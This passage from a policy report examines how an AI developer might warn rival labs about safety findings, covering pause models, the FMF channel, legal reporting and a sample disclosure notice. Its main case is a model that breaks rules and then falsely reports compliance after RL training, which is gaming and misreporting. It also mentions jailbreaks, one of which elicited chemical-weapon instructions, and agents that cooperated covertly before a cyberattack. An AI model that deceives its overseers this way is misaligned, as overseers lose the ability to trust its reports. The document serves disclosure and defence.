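| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, development is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But AI companies know roughly how capable their own models are, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns, and either condition can be more dangerous. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts back on safety if the second team is close behind and can take more precautions if the gap is wide. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks in case its rival is only slightly better.

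The result also depends on the assumption that the top score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a race between two states in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. In that model, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only if a small lead almost decides the race. The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. The United States overestimated Soviet progress and built quickly, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

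In both models, the teams learn how capable their rivals are. A warning that a training method teaches AI models to deceive their overseers reveals little about the developer's capabilities, but a warning that its new model can break into most software reveals a lot. The developer can therefore lower the risk of speeding rivals up by leaving capability results out of the warning where possible. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing discoveries could reduce enmity, which always lowers the risk in their model.

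Sharing capability findings might slow a race, but only under extreme conditions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In the model, if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals. A single warning to a few competitors falls even further short of the model's conditions, so the developer shouldn't expect it to slow anyone down.

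### How much a lone pause can achieve

Anthropic is the most prominent proponent of the view that a lone pause achieves little. In a June 2026 company post, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro repeated Anthropic's warning about less careful developers catching up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They also argued that one lab's pause would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation that was needed, Quartz (2026) reported. A Lawfare article that favors frontier developers stopping together makes the same point about a lone pause. These arguments apply to training as well as release, so the drawback they address is losing the lead, which the worked example leaves out.

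Gan quantifies the claim with a model of three labs. Each lab spends half its computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a published scenario. If one lab cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs only to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If the same limit binds all three labs, the chance falls to 6%. The lab acting alone therefore achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common limit would.

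The fall of 18 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe is much smaller than under the common rule, but it isn't negligible. To achieve it, the lab has to slow its research so much that it would take 69 months to reach a level that racing labs reach in 18. The result also depends on how rivals respond. Gan finds that if the prize for leading is small relative to the rest of a lab's value, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up. These figures illustrate a scenario and don't estimate the effect of a real pause, especially a three-month one.

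A lone pause could achieve more if rivals already want to stop. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026). The paper models two firms in this position. Each can permanently stop developing its technology, and once the risk is high enough relative to the profit from continuing, each wants to stop if the other does. If both are rational and see each other's decisions immediately, one firm can stop knowing that the other will follow. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. Learning faster can also backfire when the firms only partly trust each other, because each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

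*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which two firms can slow down and speed up again. Both race when the risk is low, but permanent racing no longer makes sense for either once the risk is high enough. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its internal progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

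The firms in these models already know how high the risk is, but real rivals may not, so a safety finding could change their minds. They might see an unexplained pause as a technical problem or a chance to win customers. The warning would give them a reason to pause too, and the pause would show that the developer takes its own evidence seriously.

### Why a warning may not be enough

The worked example treats harm from the developer's model and harm from a rival's as equal. People who think a company is more responsible for harm from its own model than from a rival's would reject that. Altman defended a similar principle in September 2026, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", Huamani and Chan reported. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute wants governments to do more to hold AI companies responsible for the risks of their technology.

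The example can include this view by giving extra weight to harm from the developer's own model. If that harm counts twice as much as harm the developer fails to prevent, pausing alone becomes slightly better than warning alone, even with a 50% chance that rivals act. A developer that accepts this view can't meet its duty to its own users by warning its competitors.

A developer that warns its rivals and then releases its model also loses bargaining power. The finding and its own decision to stop may be among the few things it could offer in return for a rival's restraint. *Racing to Ruin* shows why the decision to stop matters, since a firm that wants to stop only if others stop has nothing to respond to while everyone continues. Withholding the model doesn't prolong the risk to rivals' users, but keeping the finding secret as a bargaining chip would leave them at risk during the negotiations,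 which would be hard to defend.

Finally, rivals may ignore the warning. Similarly, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. It commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab still gains as much by going faster. Even rivals that use a safety finding may spend part of the benefit on speed. When Gan makes safety research more productive, the labs race faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. In the worked example, a similar loss would reduce the saving from the warning from 1.05 units to between 0.7 and 0.8, still well above the 0.18 from a lone pause.

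### Applying this to the four kinds of finding

For a jailbreak, a warning can nearly replace a pause. Rivals are likely to act on it, because checking for the jailbreak and fixing it are usually quick. A pause by one developer prevents little misuse, because attackers look for any model that works and nearly all of them will switch. The exception is a jailbreak that unlocks an ability only the developer's model has. Attackers then can't switch, so the developer should disable that ability until it has repaired the safeguard.

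An error in training calls for both a warning and a pause, though the pause may be short. If a grader has been reading the model's reasoning, more training could make the reasoning even less reliable, and warning a rival would not prevent that. The developer should stop the affected run until it has corrected the setup, while rivals check theirs.

A bad propensity is the hardest case to judge, because the developer rarely knows how often its rivals' models show it and may not have a fix to share. In the opening case, a delay looks better than the example's figure of 0.18 units suggests, because customers can stay with the old model and the deception could also cause harm inside the company. The developer can warn its rivals during the delay, and their experiments might shorten it. If the developer later finds that rivals' models have the same flaw and that its customers are switching to them,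 the case for continuing the delay weakens, though the developer is still responsible for its own model.

A warning to rivals is the worst substitute for a pause when the finding is a dangerous capability, because it gives them nothing to fix and may speed up their work. Restricting access to the model gains time, which is most useful to the people who can defend against the capability.

### Claude Mythos Preview

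Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the model's system card, Anthropic decided not to make it generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities, although the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the alternative, in which eleven launch partners, including Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations received access to find and fix security flaws in important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days. Partners were to share what they learned with each other as far as they could.

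Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were among the launch partners, so some of Anthropic's competitors received the model itself, but they received it to protect their software. The list of launch partners did not include OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Anthropic reported flaws to the affected software's maintainers. For many flaws that were still unpatched, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that hides the details but can later be used to prove what the company knew.

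Warning the maintainers and restricting the model would each have worked less well alone. If Anthropic had warned the maintainers but sold the model to everyone, attackers could have used it before the patches were ready. If it had kept the model back and told nobody, the flaws would still have been there when another company built a similar model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The value of the restriction therefore depended on how much software the partners could repair before those models arrived. The partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the slowest steps were now checking, reporting and patching them. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project.

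Anthropic gave up much less by restricting the model than it would have by pausing completely. It kept using the model internally, continued to sell its other models and planned to charge participants once the credits ran out. Every rival learned from the announcement what a model could now do, so the time Anthropic gave defenders may also have helped its competitors. By October 2026, Anthropic had replaced the original arrangement with three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals, which included the newer Mythos 5.1.

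## Choosing whom to tell and through which channel

The developer in the opening case can warn its rivals through an industry body, contact their researchers directly, publish its finding or go to a government. The law sometimes requires a report as well. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the natural first choice because it runs a private channel for warnings between AI companies. But some rivals aren't members, and the FMF's published rules are better suited to warnings about a jailbreak than to warnings about a deceptive model.

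### How the Frontier Model Forum's channel works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023 as a non-profit, with a mandate to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. It started with material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on the threats it had seen, the FMF helped notify researchers at the other companies, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The FMF then spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers, working out what members could share and what legal protection they needed. In March 2025, it announced that every member had signed the resulting agreement.

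The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The FMF's executive director told Congress in June that all six are party to the agreement (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

Members can share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability is a weakness that compromises a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data. A threat is an attempt to break into a model or manipulate it, and a member might share who is behind it and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

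The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine things that recipients may do with the information:

- detect threats
- develop models more safely
- plan their response to incidents
- evaluate models
- strengthen safeguards
- do safety research
- write internal safety policies
- monitor for misuse and intrusions
- find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems

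Most of these uses are explicitly limited to safety or security, which also gives the sender's intellectual property some protection. If OpenAI explains how it trained a filter, Google may use that to improve its own filters but not to make Gemini better at coding. A sender would struggle to prove a breach, though, because it can't see what a rival's engineers do with an idea once they've read it. The FMF says it has also built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential and within antitrust law, but it gives few details.

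### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported on the agreement's first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it added that the sharing had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies.

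Outsiders can't check these claims. The FMF hasn't published the agreement's text, how many warnings members have sent or which members acted on them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) ask for public information on how much members use the channel. A count of warnings would show whether members send them every week or a few times a year, and it would give attackers little help.

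OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation by Chinese competitors, who extract outputs from their models in breach of the terms of service, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Meserole describes this as a safety problem too, because distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Cooperating on distillation is easier than telling competitors that your own model deceives you, because the three companies have a common opponent and none of them has to admit a mistake. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would warn each other about deception in their own models.

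The FMF also plans to test sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and was still working on this in May 2026. In November it proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, modeled on the one used for software vulnerabilities (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The rating depends on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. It could help a recipient decide which warnings to handle first, but it doesn't apply to a model that misbehaves when nobody is attacking it.

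### How well the opening case fits

The finding in the opening case doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. The FMF lists "model autonomy" as a capability of concern, but the finding is a bad propensity, not a capability. The vulnerability category is a better match, since a model that lies about following rules has a weakness that compromises its intended function. But all the FMF's examples there involve someone attacking or tampering with a model. The FMF keeps the scope narrow to bring together the teams that work on particular risks. The developer could reasonably send its warning as a vulnerability, but the warning might then reach a jailbreak team with no say over how its company trains models.

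The published rules also don't settle whether a rival could use one possible fix, a more accurate grader, in all its training. They permit "safety-specific" model development, which would cover extra training to remove the deception. But the developer suspects that the deception comes from the RL method that also makes its model good at tasks, so a more accurate grader could make a rival's model more capable as well as more honest.

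Participation is voluntary, and no published term obliges a recipient to test its model, fix anything or even reply. A company's own safety framework could fill this gap by stating what evidence would make it delay a release. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that these frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes leave it unclear who decides. Duties for recipients might eventually come from a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning as of September (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

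A warning sent through the FMF also wouldn't reach some important rivals, because SpaceXAI, Nvidia and the Chinese developers aren't members. Nvidia's model did worst in Gray Swan's jailbreak contest. In the worked example, rivals had 70% of all use, and a warning they acted on prevented 2.1 units of harm. If companies outside the FMF had 20 of those 70 percentage points, a warning through the FMF could prevent at most 1.5 units.

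### Contacting a rival's researchers directly

A researcher who knows the right person at a rival company can warn them the same day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have needed personal contacts to draw attention to a jailbreak, and even then the results were uneven. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests many developers' models before release. The developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own deadlines and don't guarantee that they will act.

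People without contacts at a developer have a harder time getting a response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many kinds of harmful request, and included evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon. Only an automated reply came back. The company, now SpaceXAI, is not a member of the FMF, so a rival would probably need to reach its senior staff or go through a government.

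Confidentiality agreements can keep researchers from warning other developers directly. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers to find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the researchers must agree not to disclose their findings without permission. If a jailbreak also works on other companies' models, it's unclear whether the researcher may tell those companies. The company that received the report can solve this by giving permission or passing on the warning itself. Anthropic's newer program for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 has no such agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to any other affected company.

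In the opening case, direct contact lets the developer choose people who run RL training and would understand the problem. But two researchers on a call don't have the legal protections that the FMF's lawyers worked out, including those for antitrust law, and they may leave no record of what they said. The developer can get most of the benefit of both channels by sending the formal notice through the FMF and asking its own contacts to make sure the right team reads it.

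### Publishing, or using a coordinator

Publishing is the surest way to reach Chinese developers, small companies and people who run open models on their own computers. It also lets independent researchers check the finding. But it doesn't oblige anyone to act, and the developer can't take back a published finding.

A coordinator can reach companies outside the FMF without alerting attackers. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has taken reports of software vulnerabilities, worked with the affected companies on fixes and published advisories afterward. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports of AI flaws into the same process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body that would grade jailbreaks and notify every affected company and the relevant government agencies at once. FLARE-AI is at an early stage and,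 like the FMF's channel, depends on companies choosing to respond.

### Telling a government

A government can act much faster and more forcefully than a competitor, as Anthropic discovered in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Amazon's researchers then bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m. on Friday.

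The government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

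Amazon and Anthropic are both FMF members, and a jailbreak is a standard example of what its channel is for. Neither Axios nor Anthropic mentions that channel in its account. People also disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

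If Anthropic's tests are right, the order took one company's models off the market while others that could do the same work stayed in use. An official told Axios that the other models weren't a national security threat because they fell below the level of Mythos. Telling officials about a flaw that several developers share therefore has a serious drawback, because officials may quickly halt the model they are worried about and do nothing about its competitors.

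Developers can also report findings more quietly, to government institutes. CAISI, the US testing center, examined Fable's safeguards before and after the fix. Anthropic has since promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It also promised to take part in a government clearinghouse for security vulnerabilities, which a June executive order had established. The think tank CNAS (2026) proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models across the industry. That would help the developer in the opening case find out whether its rivals have the same flaw, which it can't do alone. The proposal covers jailbreaks, but officials could test for deception in the same way.

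A finding shared with a government may not stay secret. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on when agencies might have to publish what companies tell them voluntarily. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview of its unpublished review framework, so smaller developers also have less idea how officials will judge a finding.

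### When the law requires a report

The FMF distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Sharing is an ongoing exchange, usually voluntary and often before anything has gone wrong. Reporting is a formal notice to an authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets a set definition. Response means containing the event and recovering from it.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the agents cooperated beforehand. Stopping the agents and repairing the damage is response. Notifying a regulator would be reporting, and explaining to Google how the agents came to cooperate would be sharing.

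The Frontier Model Forum plays no part in mandatory reporting, according to slides it presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026. It warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a duty to report. This is plausible, though the Forum's members also have an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York uses the same threshold, and the EU uses a lower one of 10^25 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Under the California law, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

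Most of the law's definition of an incident requires actual harm, but one part comes close to the opening case. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception in evaluations designed to provoke it, so the developer probably doesn't have to report its test results if the tests were designed that way. But it might have to report the same behavior if the model deceived an engineer during ordinary work, so it should search its records of internal use as soon as it has the test results.

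New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The EU defines such incidents by their consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a worrying test result alone doesn't qualify.

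A short deadline may force a developer to report before it understands the cause. Anthropic, for example, at first misjudged its 2026 cybersecurity incidents. A developer in that position should say in its report which parts of the diagnosis are still uncertain. It must also warn its rivals separately, because none of these laws requires the authorities to share the report with them.

### Matching the channel to the finding

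The channels differ most in whom they reach and what they oblige anyone to do.

| Channel | Speed | Reach | Secrecy | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF | Unpublished; probably days | Six member companies | High | None published |
| Direct contact | Hours, with the right contact | One company at a time | Depends on the people involved | None |
| Publication | Immediate once the finding is ready | Everyone, including attackers | None | None |
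| Government institute | A day to several weeks | Officials, then any company they approach | Usually high, but not guaranteed | Officials may order a company to act |
| Report required by law | 24 hours to 15 days in California | The authority named in the law | Usually high | The developer must report; rivals have no duty |

The developer in the opening case should start with the FMF and use direct contacts to make sure the people who run RL training see the notice. SpaceXAI needs a separate message. Chinese developers will probably learn of the problem only if it is published, and publishing this finding is less dangerous than publishing a jailbreak. Telling CAISI also makes sense if the developer wants someone to test several companies' models or has reason to think a rival will ignore the warning.

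| Finding | Tell first | Tell next | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | FMF, and affected companies outside it | A coordinator such as CERT/CC; a government if the possible harm is severe | Don't publish the method before companies have a fix |
| Bad propensity | FMF, with direct contact to training teams | Government testers, then the public | Check whether it has also occurred outside tests, which may require a legal report |
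| Dangerous capability | Government, and the people who can defend against it | FMF, with as little technical detail as possible | The warning may speed up rivals |
| Error in training | FMF or direct contact | The public, soon afterward | Leave out details of the training method that rivals don't need |
| Incident that has caused serious harm | The authority named in the law | FMF, once the developer has contained the incident | The first diagnosis may be wrong |

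## Writing the notice and timing its release

Once the developer in the opening case has chosen whom to warn, it has to write a notice that a rival's engineers can use and decide how long everyone should keep it secret. Software companies have decades of practice at this, which they call coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The process works well when only one company's product has the flaw, but it gets much harder when competitors share the flaw. Parts of it also don't fit AI models.

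### How coordinated disclosure works

The steps below draw on CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* and CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency and its partners.

1. Reproduce the flaw, and record what another team would need in order to see it too.
2. Grade its severity, so that recipients know how fast to act.
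3. Notify the companies that can fix it. They should reply within a set time, such as two or three business days.
4. Agree on an embargo, a period in which those told of the flaw keep it secret while they prepare fixes.
5. Fix the flaw, let the finder check the fix, and look for other flaws of the same kind.
6. Publish the flaw together with the fix, so that users know to install it.
7. Review what went wrong, including any leak.

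CISA advises companies grading a flaw not to assume that customers have set up the recommended protections. Likewise, the developer in the opening case shouldn't assume that its customers' monitors will catch a false report. The developer has no standard scale for grading its flaw, since the FMF's proposed rating covers only jailbreaks, but it can estimate the number of false reports. At a 6% failure rate, 100,000 such tasks a month would produce 6,000 false reports.

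Embargoes on software flaws usually last a few months. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software makers, gives the makers 120 days. *SoK* (2026) sampled 1,417 of the initiative's advisories and found that the median time to fix a flaw was 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Among flaws listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median delay after publication was only two to five days, so companies want a fix ready before they publish.

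If a company fixes a flaw in its own product without contacting its peers, the peers' users can stay exposed for years. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of security teams, gives an example from DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. One DNS program had a defense against a serious attack in 1999. Many others lacked it until 2008, when someone demonstrated a practical attack, even though people had stressed the defense's importance on public mailing lists. FIRST says a company normally needn't coordinate over a flaw in an unreleased product unless similar products may have the same flaw, as in the opening case.

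### Spectre and Meltdown

Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the US Senate that disclosure between one researcher and one company was largely a solved problem, but that disclosure among many companies "remains unsolved" (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). The testimony concerned Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in the processors of competing chipmakers. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and starting on them early. Attackers could exploit this to read passwords and other secrets from memory, including on shared cloud servers.

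Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's security research team, reported the problem to Intel, AMD and ARM on June 1, 2017. According to The Verge (2018), Horn left each chipmaker to work out its own exposure and warn any other companies affected. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, which would have been August 30. Intel (2018) told Congress in a letter that Project Zero had extended the deadline to January 9, 2018, because the companies needed time to coordinate their fixes. Other people learned of the flaws much later than the chipmakers did.

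| Who | When they learned | Days after the first notice |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and ARM | June 1, 2017 | 0 |
| Google's own incident response team | Mid-July | 45 |
| Red Hat, a major Linux company | End of November | About 180 |
| Researchers at Graz University of Technology, who found the problem themselves | December 3 | 185 |
| CERT/CC and US-CERT, the federal government's response team | January 3, 2018 | 216 |

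TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) reports that the chipmakers didn't tell Google's team at first because they assumed Horn already had. The chipmakers also rarely talked to each other until early November, when they met in person with the researchers and a few affected companies, and a Google engineer explained a fix to Microsoft and others. Microsoft's Eric Doerr was still surprised later that a company would share mitigations with its competitors.

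Work on the fixes revealed the flaw before the planned disclosure. Linux developers work in public, so outsiders could see them rushing through a large change that would slow computers down. On December 26, an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why AMD's chips didn't need the change, and named the feature at fault. *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (The Register, 2018) used these clues to report the flaw on January 2. The next day, an outside researcher posted evidence of a working attack, and Google published six days ahead of schedule.

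Some of the patches then caused new problems. Intel's made computers unstable, one of Microsoft's stopped some AMD machines from starting, and another Microsoft patch let any Windows 7 user read the memory it was supposed to protect. Manion blames the complexity of the problem and, in some cases, the lack of time. CERT/CC had to write its public advice from scratch, and at first told people to replace their processors.

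SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that none of the seven companies that answered questions from Congress had told CERT/CC or US-CERT about the flaws before they became public. Intel said it had told only companies that could help and had planned to brief governments before January 9, the planned publication date. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) describes senators' anger that Intel's early list reportedly included Chinese customers. A briefing in the last few days before January 9 would have come too late, because the flaws leaked six days early. Microsoft's program for notifying governments of flaws, for example, gives them five days' notice.

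Manion still judged the process reasonably successful, because competitors cooperated and large service providers protected many users at once. Manion thought the main mistake was putting too much weight on secrecy and telling too few people.

Companies can also disagree about whether a shared flaw needs fixing. In February 2026, researchers told AMD and Intel about a new Spectre-type attack. Both confirmed it. AMD said it would release a patch, but Intel didn't think the attack warranted one, according to Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026).

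### Where AI models differ

The software process relies on a fix eventually existing, but a bad propensity may never have one. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, whereas a small code change often repairs ordinary software. For example, researchers have for over a decade studied images altered to fool classifiers, and have made little progress. A developer that promises to publish once everyone has a fix may therefore never publish.

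Even a fix that works can take longer than a patch. Filters are quick, and Anthropic had one ready within three weeks of Amazon's jailbreak report. But to remove a habit the model learned in RL, a developer has to change the training, repeat part of it and rerun the safety tests.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run a copy. They can release a corrected version, but they can't recall the old copies, and people will go on using them. Publishing a jailbreak therefore leaves those copies exposed for good. But publishing a finding about deception helps the people running the copies. Only they can protect themselves, by checking the model's reports or replacing the model, and they won't know to do so until someone tells them.

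Sharing the test is also risky. A jailbreak test contains the attack itself. A deception test is safer in that respect, but a rival that trains on its scenarios may teach its model only to pass the test, and published scenarios may end up in many companies' training data.

Most frontier AI developers can change how they train a model without outsiders seeing the change, so their fixes are less likely to reveal a secret than the Linux patches were.

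### How long the embargo should last

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients and the length of the embargo. Suppose each organization has a 1% chance of leaking in any month, independently of the others. If six organizations keep the secret for three months, the chance of a leak is about 17%. If 30 organizations keep it for six months, the chance is about 84%. Careful recipients probably leak less often. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organizations that CERT/CC had notified. But a long embargo gives outsiders time to find the flaw themselves, as the researchers in Graz did.

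Keeping a jailbreak secret protects the public until developers have a defense. In 2024, for example, Anthropic told other developers about a jailbreak before publishing it.

Secrecy is much less useful in the opening case, because the model deceives its overseers without any attacker's help, and rivals' customers keep trusting reports that may be false while the embargo lasts. An embargo of about 30 days seems reasonable. It gives a rival enough time to run a few hundred tests and prepare advice for its customers, though probably not to retrain a model. A longer embargo would mostly protect the companies' reputations.

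A short deadline could push rivals into rushed fixes like those for Spectre and Meltdown. To reduce that pressure, the developer can publish a description of the behavior on day 30, along with advice on checking a model's reports, but keep the test scenarios private. Customers can act on the advice before anyone has a fix. Publication also reaches companies that the developer can't easily contact. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws.

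The recipients should agree at the start on what would end the embargo early, such as a leak or evidence of harm outside tests. They should also have a public statement ready from the first week. If a company won't accept the embargo, the developer can wait until shortly before publication to notify it, as coordinators sometimes do with software makers. FIRST suggests that sharing groups could expel members that leak.

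The embargo should cover only what recipients say about the finding. They need to stay free to decide when to fix, pause or release their models, because an agreement between competitors on release dates would raise antitrust questions. A private embargo also doesn't extend legal deadlines, such as California's 15-day limit.

### What to put in the notice

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they need to know a model's version and how the user reached it, but most forms ask only for the model's name. The researchers designed their own tool's form with advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form has eight steps and up to 30 fields, six of them required, and later questions depend on earlier answers. A reporter can send one report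 to several developers, which matters for shared flaws because companies that receive reports rarely pass them on.

That form has to work for anyone who finds a flaw, but a developer writing to its rivals can add evidence that only it has, especially about training. The notice below is for the opening case and uses invented figures.

| Part | What the developer could write |
|---|---|
| Behavior and conditions | When our new model can't finish a task without breaking a rule, it sometimes breaks the rule and reports that it complied. |
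| Rates | New model: 18 of 300 scenarios, each run once (6%; 95% interval 4% to 9%). Same tasks with a permitted solution: 0 of 300. Model now on sale: 0 of 300. |
| Suspected cause | RL with an automated grader that reads the model's report but not the record of its actions. A copy trained without this grader gave false reports in 3 of 300 scenarios. |
| Fixes tried | With an instruction to admit any broken rule, we saw 11 false reports in 300 scenarios. The drop from 18 could be chance. |
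| What we don't know | Whether the model does this in ordinary use, whether it recognized the tests, and whether your models do it. |
| How to reproduce it safely | We attach 100 scenarios. Run them with simulated tools and no internet connection, and keep them out of your training data. We are holding back the other 200. |
| Who else knows | The other FMF members, SpaceXAI and CAISI. |
| Dates | Please confirm receipt within three business days and tell us within two weeks what you found. We will publish a summary on day 30, or sooner if the finding leaks or we learn of harm. |

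The result for tasks with a permitted solution shows rivals which condition seems to trigger the deception. They can also repeat the experiment of training a copy without the grader. The developer can describe both without revealing trade secrets, such as how it builds its graders. Listing who else knows about the finding avoids the mistake that kept Google's own team uninformed for 45 days.

If the developer attached only 20 scenarios, a rival whose model also deceived 6% of the time would have a 29% chance of seeing no failures and might dismiss the warning. With 100 scenarios, that chance falls to 0.2%. The developer should pick the 100 at random. If it sent only scenarios that its own model had failed, rivals couldn't compare their rates with its 6%, and the 200 it held back would be too easy for testing their fixes later.

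For the public summary, the developer can follow *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models. The study published its method, its scoring rules and prompts with the dangerous details removed, but restricted the full transcripts to the affected companies and peer reviewers. If the developer has also tested rivals' released models, it should send each rival the results for its own model privately and leave them out of the shared notice, so that no rival has to defend its model in front of competitors before it has had time to check the results.

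## Staying within antitrust law

A warning from one AI company to another is a message between competitors, and American antitrust law makes some such messages illegal. The developer in the opening case runs little legal risk if its notice covers only the flaw, but much more if the companies go on to discuss what they will release and when.

### What the law prohibits

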